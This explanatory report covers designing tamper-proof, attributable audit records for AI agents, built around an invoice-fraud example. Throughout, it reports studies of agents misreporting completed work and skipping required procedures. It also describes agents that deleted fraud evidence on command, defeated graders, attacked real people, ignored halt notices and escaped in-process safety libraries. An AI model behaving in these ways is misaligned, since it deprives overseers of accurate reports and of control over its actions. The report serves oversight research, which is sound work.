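# Audit signals that an AI agent cannot suppress or falsify, and that name the human authority behind its actions

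## AI agents, their records and the question of accountability

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan a step, act through tools and observe the result. Organisations use agents to pay invoices, answer customers, send messages and change software, often with nobody watching each step. Afterwards, an accountant, a regulator or an aggrieved supplier may need to establish what the agent did and whose decision led to it. They depend on whatever records were made while the agent worked.

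### How an agent acts

The loop makes a system an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, excludes any system without one, however good its model. The harness is the software around the model that turns its output into actions and returns the results as new input. It may also contain checkpoints at which a person has to approve a step. Broadly defined, the harness includes what Reid and colleagues call the scaffold, the software that connects the model to particular tools and to memory.

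Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop behind Codex, the company's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request that specifies a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final message and the loop stops. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine rather than the final message. Similarly, if an accounts agent ends with the message "all invoices cleared", its main output is the bank transfers it made.

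A model's tool call is only text until the harness executes it, and the harness may reject it or the tool may fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes between model output, agent decision and agent action. Anyone reading a log needs to make the same distinction, because a logged payment request does not prove that the payment was made.

To reach an external system, such as a bank's payment service, a tool presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof that the caller may act. The bank receives the credential and the payment order but nothing about the model, the prompt or the person who typed the request, so the bank's record of who acted depends on whose credential the agent carries. In *Back to the Future* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a common pattern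 in which people give agents their own credentials, and warns that this opens "accountability gaps", particularly in fields such as financial transactions, where a party must not be able to deny later what it did. Oswal and Cadeddu, who build control software for agents, write in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) that in every later log, what the agent did with a person's credential looks like that person's own act.

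### Where the records arise and who reads them

Several systems along this path keep logs, but usually nobody designed those logs as a set. The company that hosts the model may keep prompts and responses. The harness holds the running conversation, including tool calls and their results. The service that issues credentials and the bank each keep their own log.

The harness has access to more of the agent's work than any other part of the system, but the conversation it holds is a poor archive. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. The earlier detail is then lost unless the deployer, meaning the organisation that runs the agent and controls its systems, has saved the text elsewhere. Some customers have also arranged for OpenAI to retain none of their data, in which case OpenAI, as the model's host, cannot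 supply the missing text. The harness can log what it sent to an outside supplier's tool and what came back, but any record of what the tool did in between is in the supplier's log.

A governance signal is a record or alert, produced when an agent acts, that overseers use to reconstruct, check or stop the agent's actions. The deployer usually reads it first. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, includes collecting, retaining and analysing evidence among its ten practices. It is mainly for organisations that train and test powerful agents, but may also apply to deployers. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) predicts that auditors and regulators will ask more narrowly who had the authority to make a decision, and whether that authority was properly constituted, documented and current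 when the agent acted.

An injured party is at a disadvantage because it seldom holds any of the logs. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that in conventional logging, the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the record, which is adequate for debugging but not for a dispute. A court can draw on the law of agency, product liability, vicarious liability and contract. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, none of these doctrines divides responsibility along a chain of agents, and a court would have to rely on the record as evidence.

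### A payment of 9,400 euros

Suppose a finance manager authorises an accounts agent to pay verified suppliers up to 10,000 euros per invoice. A clerk asks the agent to clear the week's invoices. The agent hands one of the payments to a second agent, which sends 9,400 euros to the account number in the supplier's file. Someone has altered that number, so the money goes to a stranger. Yet the supplier was on the verified list, the sum was under the limit, and the clerk and both agents did only what their roles allowed. The company now has to work out what happened and who decided it.

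Piecing the events together requires records from several systems. The bank has a valid payment order with the company's credential on it. The second agent's harness has a tool call with an amount and an account number. The first agent's harness has the handoff, if its makers set it to log handoffs. The accounting system has the supplier's current bank details and may also have the old ones and the date of the change. The manager's grant of authority may be in an email or on a settings page that shows only current values.

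Even with all of that information, it is harder to say who decided to make the payment. The manager approved a class of payments but never saw this one. The clerk asked for a week's invoices but chose neither the amount nor the account. The first agent selected the payment and passed it to the second, which sent it. Whoever altered the file determined where the money went but had no authority over payments. It is also unclear whether "verified" refers only to the supplier as a business or also to the account number, and the manager may never have considered the difference.

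NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's action as a control incident only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A payment that a fraudster caused by altering the file would probably not qualify, whereas one that the second agent redirected unprompted could, even though the bank statement would look the same in both cases.

### What an audit has to establish

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can tell whether the system kept to its policies and who or what must answer for any breach. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A company can therefore audit diligently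 and still fail to establish accountability because its agents left too little evidence.

On their account, a defensible audit ends in a five-part verdict, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The parts are, in order, the action under examination, its context, a finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, the component or chain of components responsible, and the guarantee that protects the record. Each part depends on a different dimension of auditability.

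| Dimension | The auditor's question | What the invoice case calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The amount, account number, time and bank's reply, and more than a bare note that a payment tool ran |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The handoff between the agents, any refused or repeated attempt, any human approval |
| Policy checkability | Does the record settle whether the action complied? | The ceiling in force that day, and exactly what the company had verified about the supplier |
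| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | A link from the transfer back through both agents to the people behind them |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes to any of these entries |

A log can satisfy one of these dimensions and fail another. It may contain every database call an agent made but omit what each call requested and returned, so an auditor knows the calls happened but cannot reconstruct them. A log can also lack context. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the record contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether it went through on the first attempt or was rewritten to get around the policy.

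A policy check can find compliance or a violation, or the record may not allow a decision. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a certain field, and the record lacks that field for every relevant step, the policy is undecidable however many events the log contains. This could well happen in the invoice case. The auditor can easily check the ceiling, since 9,400 is less than 10,000. But if the file has only a tick beside the supplier's name, and does not show which account number somebody confirmed, the auditor cannot tell whether the payment went to a verified payee. Auditability therefore depends on the rule being checked, and the same run may be auditable for the ceiling but not for the verification.

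The scheme has two problems that affect the payment. First, Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that went unrecorded. If the log contains no human approval, perhaps nobody approved the payment, or perhaps the software failed to record the approval. Second, the chain of responsibility they describe may not include the manager, whose decision gave the agent its power to pay. The chain typically runs from a user through an agent and its tools to an outside service, sometimes with a human approval along the way. In the invoice case the user is the clerk. The manager acted earlier and outside that run, so an auditor could recover the whole chain from request to transfer without finding the manager's name.

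Nian and colleagues compare eleven earlier works and find that none covers all five dimensions. The works are weakest on integrity and lifecycle coverage. Nian and colleagues devised the criteria themselves, however, and several of the works had other aims, such as testing models before release. The comparison is better evidence of where researchers have put their effort than of how any particular company keeps its logs.

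### NIST's agent identity project

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example solutions from commercially available products, sought public advice on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. The project's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), includes two questions on auditing and non-repudiation (the property that a party cannot credibly deny having made a recorded decision or statement). The first is how to get agents to record their actions and intentions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". The second is how to ensure non-repudiation for agents' actions and "binding back to human authorization".

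Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two coalitions of companies raised similar concerns with NIST. They said that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when agents fail, and that records should clearly separate human intent from agent execution.

The concept paper treats logging and delegation as separate areas of interest. The logging work would link each action to the identity of the agent that took it, and the delegation work would link agents to specific users so that someone remains accountable. With both links, an auditor could trace the 9,400 euros to the second agent and then to a user, who may again be the clerk. The project begins with the easier case of agents inside an enterprise that has some control over them and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave external agents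 from untrusted sources for later.

The comment period closed on 2 April 2026. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a conference session on 10 November. NIST drew on the comments for *Back to the Future* in August, and a second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. By mid-November the centre had released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and begun taking feedback on a rolling basis. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as potential and gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI".) It does not yet list a practice guide, which Booth and colleagues named as the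 ultimate deliverable.

NIST's two questions correspond to two requirements on governance signals, that they be non-bypassable and that they be attributable. The first requirement comes from computer security and the second from record-keeping law and identity management, and no single founding text joins them. A signal is non-bypassable if no consequential action can take effect without producing it, whatever the agent does. An action is consequential if it has an outside effect for which the deployer or the law requires a record. In Booth and colleagues' wording the agents do the logging, but a non-bypassable signal has to arise even when the agent does not cooperate. A signal is attributable if it can be traced, with evidence, to the decision authority behind the action, meaning the person or office that was entitled to authorise the action and did so.

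## Why an agent's own report cannot serve as the record

Most agents end a task with a message about what they did, and filing these messages would be the easiest way for a company to keep an audit trail. Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that such an account is worth very little in a business dispute, where the other side wants to see who authorised the transaction, within what limits, and what happened. Neely applies this argument to agents that spend money, commit the business or advise customers, and considers a chat log enough for low-stakes work such as booking meetings.

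The case against relying on an agent's own report is that agents' reports often differ from what the agents did, and a reader usually cannot tell from the report alone when they do. Someone could accept both points and still argue that spot checks with heavy penalties would keep agents honest, so the case must also show why such checks might fail.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes an agent's plan and report, which the agent writes, from the log, which is the sequence of tool calls it executed. The studies below check the plans and reports against the logs.

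### Errors without intent

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against the conversation and tool records that preceded each report. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test.

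Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents conceded after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In one session, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it received.

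None of this requires an intention to mislead. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count an agent as overclaiming, whatever its intent, if its final response asserts an action or level of completion that its own transcript contradicts. They gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for each model to process all at once. The researchers asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review, and nothing in the prompts pressured them to deceive.

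Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it reached the model. Even by that standard, the agent left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). It disclosed the gap in only 152 of those runs. In 409 it claimed a complete review, and in 213 it did not mention the gap, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

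These rates come from coding and document review and may not apply to payments. User complaints suggest the problem also occurs outside experiments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 cases (10.3%) in which users described an agent that misreported its own actions, including one that claimed to have updated a file it had left unchanged. However, people mostly post about failures, so this figure is a poor estimate of how often agents misreport overall.

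### Training to satisfy a reader

Developers train many models to give the kinds of responses that people or other models prefer when comparing answers. An evaluator who reads only the answer may give the same reward to an agent that did careful work and an agent that merely described it. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools would return. During training, it learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from the judging model without making the predictions more accurate. Some judges are less easily misled. In another experiment they cite, persuasive boilerplate with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

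*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) measures the difference between how often a model agrees to follow a procedure and how often its tool-call log shows that it did. In the main experiment, six models had to read fifty files one at a time, though they had a tool that could process them all in a single batch. Under the default wording, no model complied in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then bypassed it in all ten of its sessions, a gap of 100 percentage points.

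Shin then compared five kinds of task across the same models.

| Task | Required procedure | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| File reading | Open each file individually | 0% |
| Privacy first | Find personal data, mask it, then analyse | 4% |
| Cross-reference | Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Interleaved reporting | Read, report the findings, then go on | 63% |
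| Audit trail | Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

The 97% and the 0% come from separate tasks. Shin did not find sessions in which a model skipped the reading and also wrote a nearly perfect audit trail.

Shin attributes the pattern to what training rewards. Evaluators like detailed explanations, so models write down their reasons, but opening files one by one earns no extra reward if the final text reads the same. The reward R(y) depends only on the text y, while the user also cares about the behaviour b. Some of the policies that earn the highest reward serve the user better than others, but the reward does not favour them. This argument shows that training on text alone does not select for following procedure, but not that a gap is inevitable, as Shin concludes. Whether a model follows a procedure then also depends on other factors, such as whether a shortcut is available. When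 Shin removed the tools that allowed delegation, compliance in file reading rose from 0% to 74.7%. In the privacy task, compliance was only 4% even though there was no batch tool, but skipping the masking step also saves work.

The models are older than those Smyth and colleagues tested, and the 0% compliance rate also depends on the prompt. When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, while GPT-4o stayed at 0%. In a further experiment, one corrective message brought the model back to the procedure in all 30 sessions. A deployer could therefore fix much of the problem Shin measured, but only if somebody notices it, and Shin noticed it by reading the tool-call log.

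### What a well-written trail proves

An auditor who finds a reason recorded beside every decision may take this as a sign of careful work. How strong a sign it is depends on how often agents that skipped the work would have written the same thing:

odds of careful work after seeing the trail = odds before × P(trail | work done) / P(trail | work skipped)

Suppose that agents produce a trail 97% of the time whether or not they did the work. The fraction is then 1, and the trail gives the auditor no evidence of whether the work was done. Shin's results do not include the second probability, because the tasks were separate, but they suggest that it may be high. Models readily wrote reasons when asked, and many also agreed to procedures that they did not carry out. The scoring in the audit-trail task also checked that each decision had a reason attached, which is easier to provide than a true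 reason.

In the invoice case, the second agent might write "supplier account verified" beside the transfer of 9,400 euros. It could write this after checking the account number against a confirmed source, after noticing only that the supplier was on the list, or after checking nothing. Another system's record of the lookup, with its time and result, would help to tell these cases apart because the lookup leaves an entry only if it takes place.

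Shin asked nine people to classify sessions as compliant or not from the text alone, without the logs. The majority recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions, so even a truthful report may not persuade a reader who cannot check it. Language models that judged the same texts averaged 40 to 53% accuracy, with a best result of 60%, whereas automatic scoring of the tool-call logs was at least 95% accurate. The human raters were not experts, and specialists might do better.

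Shin also offers a theoretical limit based on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. No analysis of a text can contain more information about the agent's behaviour than the text itself does. A text can still be informative, for example if it includes a figure that the agent could have got only by opening the right file, but even a better reader cannot recover facts that left no trace in the text.

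Checking a report works better when the reader has the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into claims and compares each with the preceding conversation and tool records. On 419 reports, it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims scored about 13 points lower, although it could search the same records. The records must also contain the relevant facts. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 further claims because the records did not establish the state of the work, even though the agents had already admitted that something was wrong with those claims.

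### Orders to remove evidence

So far, the people who run the agent have wanted an accurate account. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) uses a simulation to test what happens when they want the opposite. An agent at a financial company monitors staff messages and can read, send and delete them. It is instructed to obey the chief executive and protect the company's profitability. The messages show that an employee has found evidence of fraud and plans to tell federal authorities. After meeting the chief executive, the injured employee sends a plea for help. The chief executive then tells the agent to suppress everything the employee sent that day.

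Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models and classified all 160 responses by hand.

| Category | What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal, explicit | Reasoned about the evidence of fraud or violence, then deleted it | 85 |
| Illegal, implicit | Deleted the messages with little or no reasoning | 20 |
| Neutral | Refused to help with the crime but sought no help for the employee | 39 |
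| Ideal | Tried to get help for the employee | 16 |

Agents therefore deleted evidence in 105 runs, or about two thirds. Seven models deleted it in every run, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT 5.2 never did. GPT 5.2 tried to get help in all ten of its runs.

The two-thirds figure is a poor guide to how often agents would do this at work. Rivasseau used a single scenario and a single prompt, which stressed obedience and profit more than once, and acknowledges that models sometimes recognise a test. The experiments date from January 2026, and newer models may respond differently. But in the simulation, an ordinary instruction from the top of a company was enough to make many capable models destroy evidence, even without a hidden goal of their own.

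The deployer can also be the adversary. The company in the invoice case runs both agents and keeps most of the logs. If the unpaid supplier sues, the company may want to show that it had confirmed the account number before the money left. An obedient agent could write that in its report. The supplier cannot count on the agent to refuse, because the company chooses the model and can replace one that refuses. A recorder outside the agent would keep the agent from rewriting the record, but a deployer that controls the recorder could still edit the record, so it also needs protection against the deployer.

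### Whether audits would keep agents honest

Companies check only some expense claims and punish fraud severely enough to deter it, and they could perhaps do the same with agents' reports. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this idea with an economic model. An agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and if it commits the violation, how much effort to put into hiding it. The provider, meaning the company that trains the AI model, sets the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty. For an AI agent, the penalty can be a lower score in training, so the provider can make it far larger than any fine a person could pay.

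Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Gans and Holden's, that a violation is worth 100 to the agent, the fine is 1,000 and the chance of an audit is 20%. If an audit always finds the violation, the expected fine is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, which is more than the gain, so the agent does better to comply. If concealment works 60% of the time, an audit finds the violation only 40% of the time, and the expected fine falls to 0.2 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 80. The agent then profits from the violation as long as hiding it costs less than 20.

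More generally, an agent expects to gain from violating a rule and hiding it when g − c > p × s × F, where g is the gain, c the cost of hiding, p the chance of an audit, s the chance that the evidence survives and F the fine. Doubling the audits to 40% would raise the expected fine in the example to 160 and deter the agent, but an agent with 500 to gain would still go ahead. Hiding the violation would reduce that agent's expected fine by 240, up from 120 at the old audit rate, so it would have reason to put more effort into hiding. More auditing therefore deters some violations and encourages better concealment of the rest. Gans and Holden show that the share of remaining violators who get caught can even fall.

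If the evidence can disappear entirely, s is zero and so is the expected fine, whatever p and F are. Neither more audits nor harsher penalties will then deter an agent that gains more from the violation than it loses by hiding it. Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of the violation survives concealment, the agent cannot find out in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task. Where evidence does not survive, they recommend making concealment harder or making violations less profitable, for example by giving agents credit for stopping.

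Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a check on their methods and tried to defeat it, though no one had told them to. The evidence of the main violation survived. Gans and Holden attribute the failure to the penalty, because a disqualified agent could lose no more than the credit for the task, and to OpenAI's having fixed the grader in advance, which gave agents a reason to learn about it. Such conduct may become harder for overseers to catch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

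The model assumes the agent weighs gains against expected penalties, but Gans and Holden caution that a nominal penalty may not change how an AI agent ranks its options. A company that buys its AI model from a provider may also have no say over the penalties used in training. The company has more influence over whether the evidence survives, because it can decide where its systems keep records and whether the agent can alter them.

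### Reports and reasoning as testimony

There is a good case for keeping what agents write about their work, because a recorder outside the agent can capture a payment order but not the purpose behind it. The agent's report may include a purpose, as may its reasoning trace, the text that many models produce while working towards an answer or action. Rivasseau's results depend on such text, since a log of deletions would look the same in the 85 explicit runs, where the agent wrote about covering up a crime, and the 20 implicit ones, where it deleted the messages without comment.

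*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) relied on reasoning traces to investigate an incident in AISI's own testing. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. Investigators could not have learned this from its actions alone, but when they tested it as an explanation for the attacks, it did not hold up. The model gave invalid justifications for it and frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

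Taylor and colleagues note that another language model now commonly monitors an agent by reading its actions, its reasoning or both. An auditor working after the event does best to treat the agent's text as testimony, which may be mistaken or written to please. In the invoice case, the second agent's trace might show that it never considered whether "verified" covered the account number. That would be a valuable lead, but the auditor would still have to check it against the supplier's file and the manager's grant of authority.

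## What it means for a signal to be non-bypassable

To check an agent's account of its work, an auditor needs a record that did not depend on the agent to exist. For more than fifty years, computer security has had a specification for a component that programs cannot bypass, and the definition of a non-bypassable signal adapts that specification.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the main obstacle as the malicious user, who has a legitimate account and writes programs to get at other people's data. Operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more, and so much of that code had unrestricted access to memory that a flaw almost anywhere could expose everything.

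Anderson proposed concentrating the defence in a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, another program or a device against what the program's user is authorised to do. The hardware and software that implement the monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test for correctness. Even the operating system's own requests must go through them.

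A related principle from 1975, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. It applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. It also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It discourages reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

An agent is in much the same position as Anderson's malicious user, since it holds valid credentials and can often write and run code. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, shows that such code can easily escape a safety library that runs inside the agent's own process. The code can leave the library out, overwrite its functions, or change its verdict before another component reads it. These methods work without exploiting a bug because the agent's process has the same privileges as the library. A logging library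 in the same place would be just as easy to avoid.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's criteria to agents and concludes that only defences outside the model can be non-bypassable and tamper-proof. It adds that an outside check is non-bypassable only for the path it covers. A monitor that is a language model has a further weakness, because its input includes the text of the action it judges. If a company lets such a model decide which actions to record, the agent's wording may influence whether an action is recorded.

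### A definition for signals

A reference monitor decides whether an access may go ahead. A recorder only has to make sure that the action leaves a trace, so the conditions need some adjustment. For a stated list of consequential actions, a signal is non-bypassable if:

- every listed action that takes effect has a matching record;
- the agent cannot alter the recording component, stop it or starve it of input;
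- the effect cannot occur without the record.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which tests a component that approves or refuses agents' tool calls, gives every call an operation id so that each record can be matched to its event. Without such an id, two payments of the same amount to the same supplier on the same day could be hard to tell apart, and a single record might seem to account for both.

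An agent can avoid being recorded without tampering with the recorder. Suppose the recorder is attached to the accounts agent's payment tool. If the agent instead pays through the bank's website in a browser, the recorder still works but receives no data about the payment.

The last condition covers what the agent could do as well as what it did. If an agent calls a logging function before every payment for a year, its record is complete, but it could have skipped any of those calls. To rule that out, the deployer needs a mediation point, a component outside the agent's control through which an action must pass before it takes effect. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, describes one in the AAM/5C model, a reference design for companies that run many agents. The component logs each action before forwarding it to the system that carries it out, and rejects the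 action if logging fails.

The definition omits Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small because that requirement concerns how anyone could verify the three conditions. A recorder too large to check could still meet all three, but its owner would have little basis for claiming that it did.

### Measuring coverage

The definition leads to a simple measure for any period and any list of actions:

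coverage = listed effects with a matching record / all listed effects

Suppose the agents in the invoice case caused 50 bank transfers in one week, and the company's recorder holds 52 entries. Of these, 48 match a transfer and 4 belong to payments the bank refused. Coverage is 48/50, or 96%. The company has to match entries to transfers one by one, because dividing the number of entries by the number of transfers would give 104% even though two transfers have no record. If the disputed payment of 9,400 euros is one of those two, the company has no record of it despite the high coverage.

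The total in the denominator must come from outside the recorder. Goujon points out that a policy engine will always report that the acts it evaluated were compliant, even if other acts escaped it. The proposed test therefore starts from a log kept by the system on which the agents acted (the bank's statement, in the invoice case) and checks for acts missing from the recorder's log. Goujon would publish the count together with the share of activity that the outside log captures. Otherwise, a count of zero could mean either that no acts bypassed the recorder or that the outside log didn't capture the ones that did.

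Even if all 50 transfers match the following week, some acts may still go unrecorded. The rule of three, which Goujon uses, gives an upper limit of about 3/N on the true rate of unrecorded acts, with 95% confidence, where N is the number of acts checked. For 50 transfers, the limit is about 6%. To lower it to 0.1%, the company would have to check 3,000 transfers without finding a gap. The calculation also assumes that the acts are independent and equally likely to go unrecorded. An agent that avoids the recorder only when it has something to hide would violate that assumption and could pass thousands of routine checks.

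A single unrecorded transfer refutes the claim that a signal is non-bypassable. Because no number of recorded transfers can prove the claim, it must rest partly on an argument about the design. Goujon separates what the design implies from what must be measured. The design implies that the log contains every act the enforcement point admits, provided that the component works as specified. Measurement is needed to determine whether any act goes around the enforcement point, and the book, which is purely conceptual, contains no measurements.

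### Blocking, tamper-evidence and logging duties

A non-bypassable signal need not block anything. A payment service could record every transfer and release them all, including the fraudulent ones, and its records would still meet the definition. Conversely, a company can prevent an agent from sending email by withholding permission, and keep no record that the agent tried. However, if an action must not take effect without a record, the recorder has to be able to hold the action back when it cannot write that record, even if it never judges whether the action is right.

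Tamper-evidence protects existing records but cannot supply missing ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the threat that tamper-evidence addresses, in which an attacker takes over an agent and then erases the evidence. Son's gateway, for example, links its audit records so that a change to an old one is detectable, but an action that never passes through the gateway leaves no record. Conversely, a recorder may capture every payment but store the entries in a file that an administrator can later edit.

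Requiring logging does not make it impossible to bypass either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build logging that captures an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and asks deployers to configure it for their own circumstances. A company that follows this advice will probably have much better records, but its agents may still be able to act without leaving a record. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) similarly distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the component that checks its actions and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through that component. They hold that only enforced compliance gives guarantees that anyone can verify.

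### Signals that need the agent's cooperation

The less often agents cooperate, the more an organisation loses by relying on voluntary compliance. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents cooperate with requests from a server. The paper uses the term "governance signal" for a message to the agent rather than a record of what the agent does. The Recuse Signal is a short standard notice with which a server asks an agent to withdraw, slow down, take note of a warning or halt. Nothing enforces it, just as nothing enforces robots.txt, the file with which a website asks automated crawlers to stay away.

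In the main login experiment, agents with valid credentials had to check the free disk space on a remote server that displayed one of these notices. Munirathinam ran each version 20 times on each of five models. Without a notice, agents completed the task in 98 of 100 runs. In the halt experiments, the notice arrived while the agent was partway through a longer health check, either in the output of a command it had just run or as a message in the conversation.

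| Request | Where it appeared | Runs in which the agent complied |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | At login | 66 of 80, across four models |
| Acknowledge a warning, then proceed | At login | 0 of 100, across five models |
| Halt | In command output | 0 of 20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together; 16 of 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Halt | As a message in the conversation | 0 of 20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together |

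The 66 withdrawals were unevenly spread across the models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o in 15 of 20 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. The fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, registered the request to withdraw in only three runs and complied in none of them, so Munirathinam left it out of the total. The wording of the task also affected whether a model withdrew. In a smaller trial, GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs, but when it was also told in its instructions that the server's owner had authorised the check, it went ahead in four out of five.

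GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mentioned the halt request in all 20 runs when it arrived in the conversation, but still finished the job. They never mentioned it when it arrived in command output. In both cases, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average.

The result for warnings is the most relevant to audit. An agent that receives a warning is supposed to acknowledge it and then continue, but every agent continued without acknowledging it. An operator who relied on agents to pass on such warnings would therefore have received none.

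Munirathinam also tested a harness that scans every tool result for the halt notice and ends the loop itself. On a simulated task with six models, it stopped the agent in all 120 runs. Without the harness, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%). Because the harness gives the agent no further turn, its perfect score was guaranteed by design and shows only that the software worked as intended. The harness would not affect an agent running outside that loop.

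These were small trials of older models on short, harmless tasks. An agent that runs two more read-only commands and then reports the halt may be winding down rather than defying the request. Newer models may well cooperate more often. But even a high compliance rate applies only to the model and instructions tested.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Enforcement from outside also has limits. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the rule. Such a mechanism can base its decision on what the program has done and is about to do, but not on what the program will do later or might have done instead.

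Schneider proves that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. Whether a run of the program complies with such a rule must depend only on that run. A run that breaks the rule must also do so at a definite step, after which nothing can make it comply. Formally, if a run σ breaks the rule, then for some i, the first i steps of σ followed by any continuation τ also break it.

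The rule "no listed transfer takes effect before its record exists" is a safety property: an unrecorded transfer breaks it permanently as soon as it goes through. "Every transfer is eventually recorded" is not a safety property, because a missing record could still arrive at any later time. A 60-second deadline would make the breach definite, but the money would already have left by then, and a monitor cannot stop time from passing. A company that wants to prevent unrecorded transfers, and not just discover them, therefore has to require the record first.

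Schneider's monitors act by stopping the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extends the analysis to monitors that can also insert actions into the program's sequence, which is closer to what a recorder does when it adds a log entry before a payment. Even when a rule is a safety property, either kind of monitor can enforce it only if it can detect the relevant step and hold it back. Several common situations make that difficult.

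### Hard cases

Suppose the agent made the two unrecorded transfers using the clerk's login on the bank's website. The bank's log shows them as the clerk's own payments. If the company counts only transfers made under its agents' own credentials, it finds 48, all recorded, and reports 100% coverage. The true figure is 96% (48 of 50).

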